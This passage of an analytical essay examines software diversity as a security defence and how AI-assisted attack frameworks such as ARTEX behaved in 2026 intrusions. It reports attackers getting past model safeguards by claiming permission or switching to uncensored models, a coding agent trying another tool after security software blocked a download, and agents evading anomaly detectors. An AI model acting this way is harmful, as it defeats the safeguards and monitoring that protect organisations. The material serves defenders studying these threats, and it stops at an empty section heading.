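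A supplier can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. If it sends an update to 1% of computers and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, a fault that would have crashed every computer crashes only that 1%. But the other 99% get protection an hour later. In the reuse model, this delay does the most harm when each variant has few targets. Tailored attacks therefore put pressure on suppliers to update faster, which leaves less time to catch mistakes.

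A customer could instead put different security products on different computers, so that a faulty update from one supplier would leave some computers running. The customer would then have to pay for and manage two products, which is the objection Aucsmith raised about operating systems.

### Three kinds of attack

Birman and Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. They had examined the question at a 2007 workshop about a US Air Force plan to run nearly identical software on its desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three kinds.

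| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of making systems alike |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how somebody set up a system | Helps defenders, because experts can check one set-up thoroughly |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | Helps attackers, because one flaw works everywhere |
| Trust | Computers that accept requests from others in the same network | Helps defenders, because attackers have fewer kinds of machine to choose an entrance from |

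The workshop participants recommended that the Air Force go ahead with identical desktops and add automated diversity to protect them from technology attacks. They assumed, without data, that configuration attacks were the most common, and they expected attackers to turn to the other two kinds once configuration mistakes became rare.

Diversity can both help and harm defenders. Suppose a network could use one system or five, and each system has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw this year. With one system, there is a 10% chance that an attacker can break into every machine. With five, the chance that all five systems are open to attack falls to 0.001%, but the chance that at least one is open rises to 41%.

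The mixed network is much safer for a hospital that can treat patients with only some of its computers working, but it is about four times as likely to fail for a company with one secret that every computer can read. The company would benefit from diversity only if it also reduced the trust between its computers.

### What mixed crops show, and how worms differ

The comparison with crops draws on experimental evidence. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in the Chinese province of Yunnan, where farmers were persuaded to plant mixed varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. Compared with control plots of a single variety, susceptible varieties grown among resistant ones had 94% less severe rice blast, a fungal disease, and yielded 89% more.

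ECHOcommunity notes that some of the extra yield may have come from better light, because the susceptible plants were taller than their neighbours. Some combinations of varieties did not control the disease. But the scale of the trial and the size of the effect are good evidence that mixing varieties can slow a disease that spreads from plant to plant.

A computer worm can spread in the same way, so mixing systems can bring its reproduction number below one. Suppose a worm has a reproduction number of 4 when every computer is vulnerable, and five systems are equally common. If the worm can attack only one of them, one in five of its attempts reaches a computer it can infect. Each infected machine then causes 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 new infections on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the worm can attack two systems, the number is 1.6 and it spreads.

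The table also shows the final size of a large outbreak, calculated with a standard model in which machines contact each other at random and each infected machine spreads the worm until its owner cleans and protects it.

| Systems the worm can attack | New infections per infected machine | Share of all machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Close to 0% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 53% |
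| 4 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 98% |

With Bradner's three systems, a worm that can attack just one would still cause 1.33 new infections per infected machine. An even mix is also unrealistic, because organisations tend to standardise. If every machine in an office runs the system the worm can attack, the worm can spread through that office as if there were no diversity.

The comparison with rice fails because a fungus cannot choose its host or plan ahead. A worm's author can learn which systems a network uses and give the worm an attack for each. Being able to attack two systems instead of one takes the worm above the threshold, so the protection depends on how difficult the second attack is to develop. An attacker who contacts every target directly does not need the worm to spread and only has to pick the right attack for each machine.

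### Giving each machine a random secret

Writing a different operating system for every computer is impractical, but software can automatically make copies of the same program differ. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley proposed changing details that matter to an attacker but not to the user.

Their example was a buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input but doesn't check the input's length. Input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who chooses the new address can take control of the program. To do this, the attacker must know how far the stored address is from the start of the input and where the code to run is located. These positions are often the same in identical copies of a program. Shmatikov's *Address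 Space Layout Randomization* explains that this is why Slammer could use the same code on 75,000 servers.

Forrest and colleagues altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. Whenever a function used more than 16 bytes of temporary storage, the compiler added 8 to 64 bytes of padding, in steps of eight, so each compiled copy had a different layout. A known attack on a Linux printing program stopped working because it no longer reached the address it had to overwrite. The two programs they timed ran at almost the same speed and needed roughly 10–15% more temporary storage.

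This was a demonstration rather than a strong defence. There were only eight possible amounts of padding, so an attacker who had to guess the exact amount would succeed one time in eight. The attacker's code also stayed at a predictable position elsewhere in memory. Later systems moved whole sections of a program to random positions, a method called address-space layout randomisation. Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would add this kind of diversity to Windows Vista, and Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication".

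The protection depends on how many positions are possible. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux system. Their attack had to guess only one position, from 65,536 possible values (16 bits of randomness). A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, but Apache replaced it, so the attacker could try again. On average the attack succeeded after 216 seconds.

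If the position stays fixed, an attacker who tries every value in turn needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If the system chooses a new position after every guess, the attacker can no longer rule values out, and the average rises to 65,536. Choosing new positions more often therefore at most doubles the work, which is why Shacham and colleagues found that it added at most one bit of security. A larger range helps far more, because each extra bit doubles the work. At the same rate of guessing, 32 bits would take about 164 days and 40 bits about 115 years.

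Even 16 bits of randomness could slow a worm by forcing it to spend several minutes on each machine. But an attacker who doesn't care which machines they compromise can make one guess on each of 65,536 machines and expect to get into one. Wrong guesses also cause crashes, a drawback that the Air Force workshop considered serious for military systems that have to keep running.

*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes another design, which needs no secret. It runs several variants of a program on the same input and watches for differences in their behaviour. If two variants use separate ranges of memory addresses, an attack that relies on a particular address can work on at most one of them, so the other will behave differently and reveal the attack. Knowing both layouts doesn't help the attacker, because the same input has to compromise both variants. The drawback is that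 the defender has to run everything at least twice.

### Diversity that costs labour and diversity that keeps a secret

Forrest and colleagues gave two reasons why diversity would help, and AI affects them very differently. They argued that if attackers had to craft each intrusion for a particular machine, the cost would rise so much that only valuable targets would be worth attacking. They also said that random variation automatically generates "secrets" that an attacker would need to know.

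Herley made the same cost argument about targeted attacks, and it weakens as labour becomes cheap. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this Anthropic model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, a system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

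If each of five systems cost $20,000 to search, an attacker could search them all for $100,000. A crash is much less useful to an attacker than control of a machine, and the model failed to turn a flaw in one virtual machine program into a working exploit, even though it had the source code in these searches. But it produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, where its predecessor had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The mix of systems in Guan and colleagues' test network did not stop their experimental worm.

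A better model doesn't make a random secret easier for attackers to guess. If the secret was chosen uniformly at random from a trillion values, each guess has a one in a trillion chance of being right, whoever makes it. Cheap computing may let an attacker guess more often, but the target also limits the rate, and making the secret a few bits longer can cancel the gain.

However, an attacker may not have to guess where something is in memory, because a second flaw in the program may reveal it. AI reduces the labour needed to find such a flaw. Mythos Preview got past random layout in the kernel, the core of the operating system, when it gained higher privileges on Linux and other systems. Random layout also does nothing against flaws that don't depend on memory layout, such as one that makes a website show one customer's records to another.

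The argument for keeping varied systems anyway is that they delay attackers and limit how much fails at once. AI may reduce the delay more than it reduces the attacker's costs. A small human team would probably study five systems one after another, but AI agents can study all five at the same time, so extra systems may add little time.

Diversity's protection against losing every system at once lasts longer. In the earlier example, each of five systems had a 10% chance of having a serious, exploitable flaw. If AI raised that chance to 50%, an attacker could break into all five about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a single shared system. At 90%, the figures would be 59% and 90%. Diversity still reduces the risk of losing everything, but by much less once attackers can find a flaw in almost any system. Defenders can bring the chance of an exploitable flaw back down by using the same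 models to find flaws first. These figures assume that flaws in different systems are unrelated, which is often untrue.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Engineers of safety-critical systems had hoped to use diversity to make software more reliable, by having separate teams each write their own version of the same program. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two versions will rarely fail on the same input.

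*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. They were all given the same specification, and each independently wrote a program that examines radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the least reliable succeeded on 99% of the tests.

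Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced 127 such tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 tests, and eight failed on two of them. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders as seen from a given point. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so a common teacher cannot explain them all.

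Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from one small problem and that several versions might still be better than one. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little help, make the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected by chance.

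Most of the shared failures came from two similar conditions about circles. The specification asked about the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the supplier or the programming language helped little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

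Ron and colleagues nevertheless found that voting helped. They formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A majority can be wrong only if two programs fail on the same test, so the groups' remaining failures are shared ones.

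Shared mistakes are worse for security than these averages suggest. The test inputs were random, and even the worst group failed on only 419 in a million, but an attacker would look for those inputs and use only them. A second program written by a different agent offers no protection if it has the same flaw, even if its code looks very different.

AI-written programs with different purposes can also share flaws. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write web applications such as shops, blogs and dashboards. For each model, they recorded which kinds of flaw accompanied visible features such as a login page or a file upload. They used these records to predict the flaws in new applications without seeing the code.

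According to one scanning tool, the researchers correctly predicted at least one flaw in 69% of the new applications, compared with 10% for random predictions of the same number of flaws. With another tool, the figures were 73% and 20%. The records also worked on kinds of application left out when the researchers compiled them, which suggests that the models have general coding habits. Predictions were less complete when the researchers used another model's record, so each model seems to have its own pattern of mistakes.

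The scanners flagged suspicious code, but the researchers did not show that an attacker could exploit every instance. In a manual check, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were genuine insecure patterns. Many flaws also disappeared when the researchers reworded a request, and the models scored between 12% and 36% on the study's measure of persistence. The study included no human-written applications for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI has made software more uniform.

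These results suggest that AI could replace one kind of similarity with another. If thousands of companies have a model write their software instead of buying the same product, a flaw in one company's code will not automatically affect the others. But the companies may have similar flaws in similar places, and an attacker with AI can adapt an exploit to each with little effort. The companies could then keep part of the risk of a monoculture but lose its main advantage, because a patch for one company's program will not fix the rest.

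### Detectors that differ, and defenders with the same model

Defenders can vary how they detect attacks as well as the software they run. Forrest and colleagues pointed out that the immune system gives each individual a unique set of defences, which helps control the spread of disease through a population. They proposed building a profile of each computer's behaviour, at first to confirm its identity. Such a profile can also serve as a detector that raises an alarm when a machine departs from what is normal for its own users and programs.

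Suppose an attacker moves through 20 computers, each with a detector that has a 10% chance of noticing. If the detectors are identical and the attack looks the same to each, they either all notice it or all miss it, so the chance of an alarm is 10%. If the detectors differ enough to fail independently, the chance that at least one notices is 88%, even though no single detector has improved.

Using different detectors also makes it harder to test an attack in advance. An attacker can easily obtain a popular security product and test against it, but cannot easily obtain the private records that one company's detector used to learn normal behaviour. As with random memory layout, this advantage lasts only while the attacker cannot learn or guess what the detector treats as normal. An attacker who has already broken in may be able to study the records, and one who uses a stolen password for ordinary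 administrative work may do nothing that differs from the recorded behaviour.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of 1,000 computers raises one on 0.1% of days, the company has to investigate one a day on average. Staff must also work out what each machine's detector classes as normal. A single product with the same rules everywhere is easier to understand and correct.

AI could push defenders towards that kind of uniformity if many of them choose the same leading model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. This may remove thousands of weaknesses before attackers find them, but a type of flaw the model tends to overlook could remain in all the software it checks.

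Running one model repeatedly doesn't automatically produce varied results. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues ran many copies of Mythos Preview on the same program, they told each copy to concentrate on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Different models can also produce overlapping results. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. That doesn't show whether the models also miss the same flaws, but Ron and colleagues' programs suggest that models from different suppliers can share blind spots.

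As with Lohn's layers of defence, a second AI detector adds protection only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. To find out how much two detectors overlap, an organisation has to test them on the same attacks and count how many both miss.

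## How alike AI-assisted attacks are in practice

Attackers and defenders use many of the same AI models, so AI-assisted attacks may share patterns, just as AI-written programs share mistakes. Laboratory tests have shown that models can vary an attack's code and wording for every target. Reports of real intrusions in autumn 2026 give some idea of how much attackers did this.

### The same frameworks and the same weaknesses

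In March 2026, most criminals who used AI still used it for individual tasks. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists researching flaws, polishing phishing messages, debugging malware and summarising stolen data. VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports that Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents, partly because agents were unreliable.

*ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), notes that by September the most advanced attackers were starting to hand longer sequences of work to AI. In November, GTIG described growing use of agentic attack frameworks, software in which AI agents plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion. These frameworks let a small group attack many organisations at once, which doesn't require a new method for each victim.

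Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September to these frameworks. It also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, Martin reports. ARTEX was attracting the most attention. The agency named five other frameworks, including PentAGI and RedAmon, and said that particular tools come and go.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a tool whose agents turn a goal stated in ordinary language into commands. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to one from an outside provider. Its developer released it in summer 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October, after reports of abuse. By then other people had made copies and modified versions, and a commercial version remained available. In early November, researchers found more than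 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-backed hackers have used it.

Many of these attackers also chose the same models. On the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems covered by the FBI's alert, the Flash family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominated. These models were capable and cheap, and showed no visible resistance when users described their work as penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses).

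Most of the methods the FBI lists for ARTEX users are familiar. The users exploited weak administrator passwords, passwords left in the code of web pages, missing login checks and common types of flaw in web applications. They then installed remote-control programs that anyone can download. The FBI could assign this activity to existing categories in the ATT&CK catalogue, but some of those categories are broad enough to fit a new method too. The NCSC's finding is stronger evidence because it concerns the weaknesses themselves.

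A second framework, CyberStrikeAI, also began as an open-source tool for authorised testing. The security company ThreatBook acquired it in late September 2026 and discontinued it two months later because attackers were abusing it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

### An intrusion that changed course

The most detailed public account of such an attack is Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attackers got in through a web application custom-built for the provider. The servers they compromised communicated with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel.

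| Time | What the attackers had done |
|---|---|
| About 7 minutes after the first recovered command | Begun searching subscriber records, including names, addresses and phone numbers |
| Within 13 minutes | Put web shells, small programs for running commands remotely, on three more servers |
| Within minutes of failing to connect to an outside server | Built a relay through another of the provider's servers |
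| Within a few hours | Carried out all the activity that Microsoft observed, up to the point where defenders contained it |

These times leave out any preparation before the first recorded event. The attackers collected data while they were spreading to more servers and setting up the relay.

The attackers repeatedly changed their approach after a failure. When database logins failed, they tried other accounts and service names. They repaired a program that was misreading some of its results. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), they also lengthened a timeout from six seconds to eight after one attempt failed. When the compromised servers could not reach the outside directly, the attackers found one that could and sent the others' traffic through it.

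Decipher attributes the relay to an autonomous system, but Microsoft could only link the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI and could not show how the operator and the AI had divided the work. A skilled person with good scripts might have made the same corrections, though probably not as quickly while also running the other parts of the attack.

Microsoft called the techniques "largely familiar". Relaying traffic through a neighbouring server is an old technique with its own entry in ATT&CK. The attackers tailored their choice of server to this provider's network, so only some details of the attack would be useful to the next victim.

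| Feature of the intrusion | Value to the next victim |
|---|---|
| Hash of a web shell | Helps only if the attackers upload exactly the same file |
| Address of the control panel | Helps until the attackers move |
| Accounts, timeout and relay route | No help, because they suited this provider's network |
| A web application starting a command shell | Helps against any attack that includes this step, whatever its files and addresses |

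The last feature could also cause false alarms, since some legitimate web applications start command shells. Within about a month, the operator had replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed "Hounded", but kept the same address and infrastructure. This is a single case, but it fits Gen Digital's advice to watch for reused servers when attackers can easily replace their software.

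### Seven more intrusions

Microsoft described seven other attacks that probably involved AI, according to Geller's *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) lists the victims, including a government organisation, a retailer, a national rail company and a university. The attackers entered through several web applications and looked for different things, such as gift-card records and cloud credentials.

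The intrusions nevertheless shared a way of labelling tasks, a style of writing commands, and a rapid cycle of trying, failing and correcting. Microsoft could not link them to one operator, control panel or campaign. If the attackers were unrelated, the similarities probably came from their software or models. A defence that recognised the labels could then link attacks by unrelated attackers.

That conclusion depends on how Microsoft found the seven cases. If it searched for the labels, all seven were bound to share them, and it would have missed AI-assisted attacks with different labels or none.

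ARTEX users also adapted to their victims' defences. The FBI reports that some inventoried security software to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's product. Others tried several known ways of using stolen credentials to reach the servers that control a Windows network, and security software blocked at least some of these attempts. Switching between known techniques helps an attacker only if the victim's defences miss one of them.

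Attackers who work fast enough may not need to vary their attacks. In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Suppose an attacker runs 20 intrusions at a time and each takes three hours. If a warning takes a day to reach other organisations, the attacker can use the same technique on 160 targets before it arrives. In the reuse model, the delay *m* is then about 160 targets. If the campaign has only 100 targets, it ends before the warning can protect any of them.

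### What attackers ask AI to do

Cisco's Talos group collected logs of prompts that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on attackers' computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, sorts the attackers' uses of AI into three categories. Some had models write malicious software, others used them to expand criminal operations, and many looked for software flaws. That last group included people hunting for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws.

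None of these categories is specifically about tailoring attacks to victims, though writing software and finding flaws more quickly both make tailoring cheaper.

Attackers' gains depended heavily on their existing skill. Novices could get a model to write working malware, but its functions were limited and they could do little to update or improve it. Skilled attackers got the models to produce sophisticated software. A novice who can't safely change a program is likely to reuse it, so giving everyone the same model doesn't automatically make their attacks varied. Frameworks may ease this limitation because they also automate much of the testing and correction. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex intrusions.

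Attackers rarely had to be inventive to get past the models' safeguards. Most told the model that they had permission. One attacker found a model too restrictive and switched to an uncensored one, which did the task.

### How shared software and models could leave traces

A framework adds fixed material to every attack unless its user removes it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists several traces that the ARTEX framework may leave. Web requests may contain the word "artex" in the field that normally identifies the browser. File names may follow related patterns, sometimes with numbers in sequence, and new accounts may appear within seconds.

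Attackers can easily change a name in a web request. The FBI warns in a notice that they may do so after their first survey of a target, and that some requests contain reassuring words such as "authorized". It also lists about 100 internet addresses but cautions that some may later belong to innocent services.

The pace of an attack is harder to disguise. The FBI says AI agents make decisions quickly, modify failed requests at once and immediately use any credentials they discover. An attacker could add delays to look more like a person, but would lose some of the speed that makes the framework attractive. Defenders would still have to distinguish the agents from ordinary automated software, which can also send many requests per second.

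AI-assisted attacks may share patterns that come from the model, such as how it names files or what it tries first. If a model gives its working folder the same kind of name in 80% of intrusions, one rule would catch 80% of the attacks that use that model, whoever runs them. Several weaker patterns could be just as useful. If five patterns each appear independently in 30% of intrusions, the chance that an intrusion has none of them is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A defender who checks for any of the five would catch the other 83% or so.

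As with AI-written emails, detection is difficult because honest people use the same models. Emoji and chatty comments in code led Microsoft to suspect that a group it calls Coral Sleet had written it with AI, but an office worker's AI-written script may contain them too. If one in 1,000 AI-written scripts on a company's computers is malicious and all the scripts share some trait, a rule based on that trait produces 999 false alarms for every attack it catches. Traces of the ARTEX framework are more distinctive, because few people other than attackers and security testers have any reason to run it.

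Research on ordinary code gives mixed evidence about how similar one model's programs are to each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from one model had very similar structures, even when the prompts used different strategies. Programs from different models varied more. By contrast, *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (2025) treats variation as a known problem, because the same prompt can produce substantially different code each time.

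Both findings can be true because two programs may differ a lot by one measure and little by another. Hortea and colleagues' file-stealing programs, for instance, had different structures but shared short sequences of code. Attackers can also try to hide a model's style. *code_transformed* (2025) found that models write quite differently from people by default but can imitate human code when they have an example to follow.

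*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect machine-written code, offers three hypotheses for why AI-written programs look alike: models learn from overlapping collections of code, most models have similar designs, and some tasks have few workable solutions. The third would also apply to human attackers, and would still apply if attackers switched models, because if a flaw can be exploited in only two ways, every attacker has to use one of them.

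### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that language models resemble each other comes from ordinary writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety.

Each pair of answers was scored for similarity in meaning, using a learned representation of text. Identical answers would score 1, while answers to unrelated requests averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

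Some of the overlap was word for word. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page. If models repeated phrases like this in phishing emails, a filter could recognise the same phrases in emails from unconnected attackers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these scores show. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will score higher than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times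 as often, so they were more alike than a shared request alone would explain.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the study's main example, a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In the new test, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but many rarer comparisons also appeared. If the answers are independent, two chosen at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time. A defender could make use of one very common choice even if the remaining answers vary.

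Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. That comparison matters for security because human attackers also repeat themselves, often by using the same toolkits. Models could produce repetitive output and still make attacks more varied than before.

There are other reasons to doubt that the result carries over to attacks. A person who asks for a metaphor usually accepts what the model offers, but an attacker whose program triggers an alarm will ask for another program. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting models for variety reliably increased it, and Hortea and colleagues found the same with malware.

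An agent's actions also depend on what it finds. Two agents with the same habits may begin in the same way, but if one finds a database password and the other an unprotected upload page, their later commands will differ. Shared habits should therefore be easiest to see at the start of an intrusion. Nobody appears to have measured this in real attacks.

Similar meaning may not give a defender much to match. Two fraudulent emails that ask for an urgent payment can have a high similarity score, but an honest request from a supplier can score just as high against either of them. *Artificial Hivemind* makes it plausible that unrelated attackers will receive similar ideas from their models, but it is only weak evidence that those ideas will contain a feature that is rare outside attacks.

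### Which attacks investigators see

The reports from autumn 2026 cover only attacks that somebody noticed, which could make attacks look more alike than they are. The NCSC found that current frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, and warned that future ones may be stealthier.

Suppose 500 attacks use a common framework and another 500 are bespoke. If defenders detect 80% of the framework attacks and 10% of the bespoke ones, investigators would see 400 framework attacks and 50 bespoke ones. They would conclude that 89% of attacks use the framework, when only half do.

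Other sources have similar gaps. Talos has its logs because attackers left them behind, and more careful attackers may have used AI differently. The count of 1,600 ARTEX control panels includes only those visible from the internet. DeepSeek was the dominant model on the ARTEX systems in the FBI's alert, but attackers who use their own software may choose other models.

Investigators also have to decide which attacks involved AI. They may look for speed, quick corrections, or a known framework. An attacker who uses a model to research the victim and write one careful program may leave none of these signs, and investigators would then count the attack as an ordinary human one. The most closely tailored uses of AI could therefore be missing from the statistics.

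Security companies have a commercial interest in what they report, since a company that sells automated defence benefits if its customers worry about automated attacks. Google's pages on agentic attacks invite readers to book a demonstration of its threat intelligence service or contact its consultants. Microsoft's account of the internet provider came with search queries for use in its own security product. This is a reason to be more cautious about claims of a "new era" than about specific observations, such as the times of commands on a server.

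The NCSC's finding that the weaknesses were familiar agrees with Microsoft's remark about techniques. The NCSC has no product to sell, but it does have its long-standing advice on basic security to promote. Several news reports about the internet provider repeat Microsoft's account and add no independent evidence.

Basic facts about an incident may also be unsettled. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that one ARTEX campaign had enabled access to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. A version published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those customers, so the number of actual victims could be much lower.

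### What would show that techniques had become bespoke

Attackers may have kept to familiar techniques in autumn 2026 because those techniques still worked. AI models have behaved similarly in tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, and that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

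The models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network had no easy way in, and they designed their own experiments and tools. A week after publishing its finding about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If defenders fix the common weaknesses, attackers with such models may use a wider range of techniques.

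Investigators could test whether earlier attacks still help to detect later ones by taking 100 intrusions by attackers using the same framework, writing detection rules from the first 50, and applying them to the rest. If the rules caught 45 of the later intrusions and rarely flagged harmless activity, the techniques would still be repeating. If they caught only five, and also flagged 10% of harmless activity, defenders would have learned nothing from the first 50 about techniques that could help protect the other victims.

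The investigators would have to choose in advance how narrowly to describe a technique, because the result would depend on that choice, as it did for the Notepad++ campaign. A suitable rule would describe a step in enough detail to raise an alarm without depending on one victim's account names or network.

The victims should also have similar systems. An attacker may use one method on a Windows network and another on a Linux server because the first would not work on Linux. Different techniques against nearly identical systems would be much better evidence that attackers were deliberately varying their techniques, or that their agents were doing so unprompted. Running the same test on intrusions without AI would show whether the variation was new.

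Finally, the sample would need attacks that no detection rule had found, which could include cases discovered through a ransom demand or stolen data offered for sale. Otherwise investigators would be testing rules mainly on attacks that existing rules already recognise. Microsoft's eight cases cannot settle the question, because the victims ran different applications and Microsoft may have grouped the attacks by their shared labels.

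## Defences that need no earlier victim

Even if attackers used different files, servers and messages for every target, each attack would still have to do something on the victim's systems. Defenders can look for that activity or limit what anyone can do there.

### Rules about behaviour

A behavioural rule describes something a program does while it runs. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when an unfamiliar program reads the passwords saved in a browser. Rewriting the program doesn't help the attacker, because every version that reads the passwords triggers the rule. But the attacker can avoid the rule by getting the passwords another way, such as asking the user for them. Behavioural rules therefore still depend on attackers reusing techniques, and analysts usually write them after studying earlier attacks.

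These rules also need legitimate software to behave differently from attackers, but AI coding tools often don't. *AI 編碼工具觸發端點資安規則 恐模糊正常與惡意行為界線* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a week of data that Sophos collected from Windows computers in June 2026. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex all triggered rules meant to catch intruders. Of the activity that Sophos blocked, 56.2% involved access to passwords or other credentials. One cause was GStack, a popular set of add-ons for coding tools, which unlocks saved browser data for its browsing feature.

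In another case, security software stopped Codex from downloading an installer with one Windows tool, and Codex immediately tried another. Microsoft had seen similar quick corrections in the AI-assisted attack on the internet provider, so this behaviour alone doesn't identify an attacker.

Sophos suggests basing exceptions on which program started the agent, which folder it is working in, and the reputation of the site it downloads from. An attacker can imitate each of these. Sophos advises against exceptions for access to credentials, even though the rules covering that access caused most of the blocks.

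### Comparing a system with its own past

Anomaly detection looks for departures from what is normal for a particular person, computer or network. Suppose an accountant's computer usually opens files on two servers during office hours. If it reads 4,000 engineering drawings one night, the detector can raise an alarm even if nobody has attacked another company this way. It can also catch an intruder who uses a stolen password and no malware. 葉 quotes CrowdStrike figures according to which 82% of the attacks the company detected in 2025 involved no malware.

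An attacker can train some detectors to treat an attack as normal. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an account reads more than twice as many files as it did the day before. An attacker who increases the number by half each day could reach about 58 times the original level in ten days without an alarm. Comparing each day with the past three months would slow the attacker down a lot, but the detector would also take longer to adjust to legitimate changes, such as when the account's user starts a new job. If the attacker was already inside when the detector started learning, the detector may treat the intrusion as normal.

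Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to be harder to detect than human intruders. Human operators develop habits that defenders can learn, but agents could vary their behaviour and keep each action below the level that triggers an alarm. They could also use the same tools as the AI agents that run companies' networks. These are predictions, and the attack frameworks investigators saw in autumn 2026 produced a lot of detectable activity.

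### Why most alarms can be false

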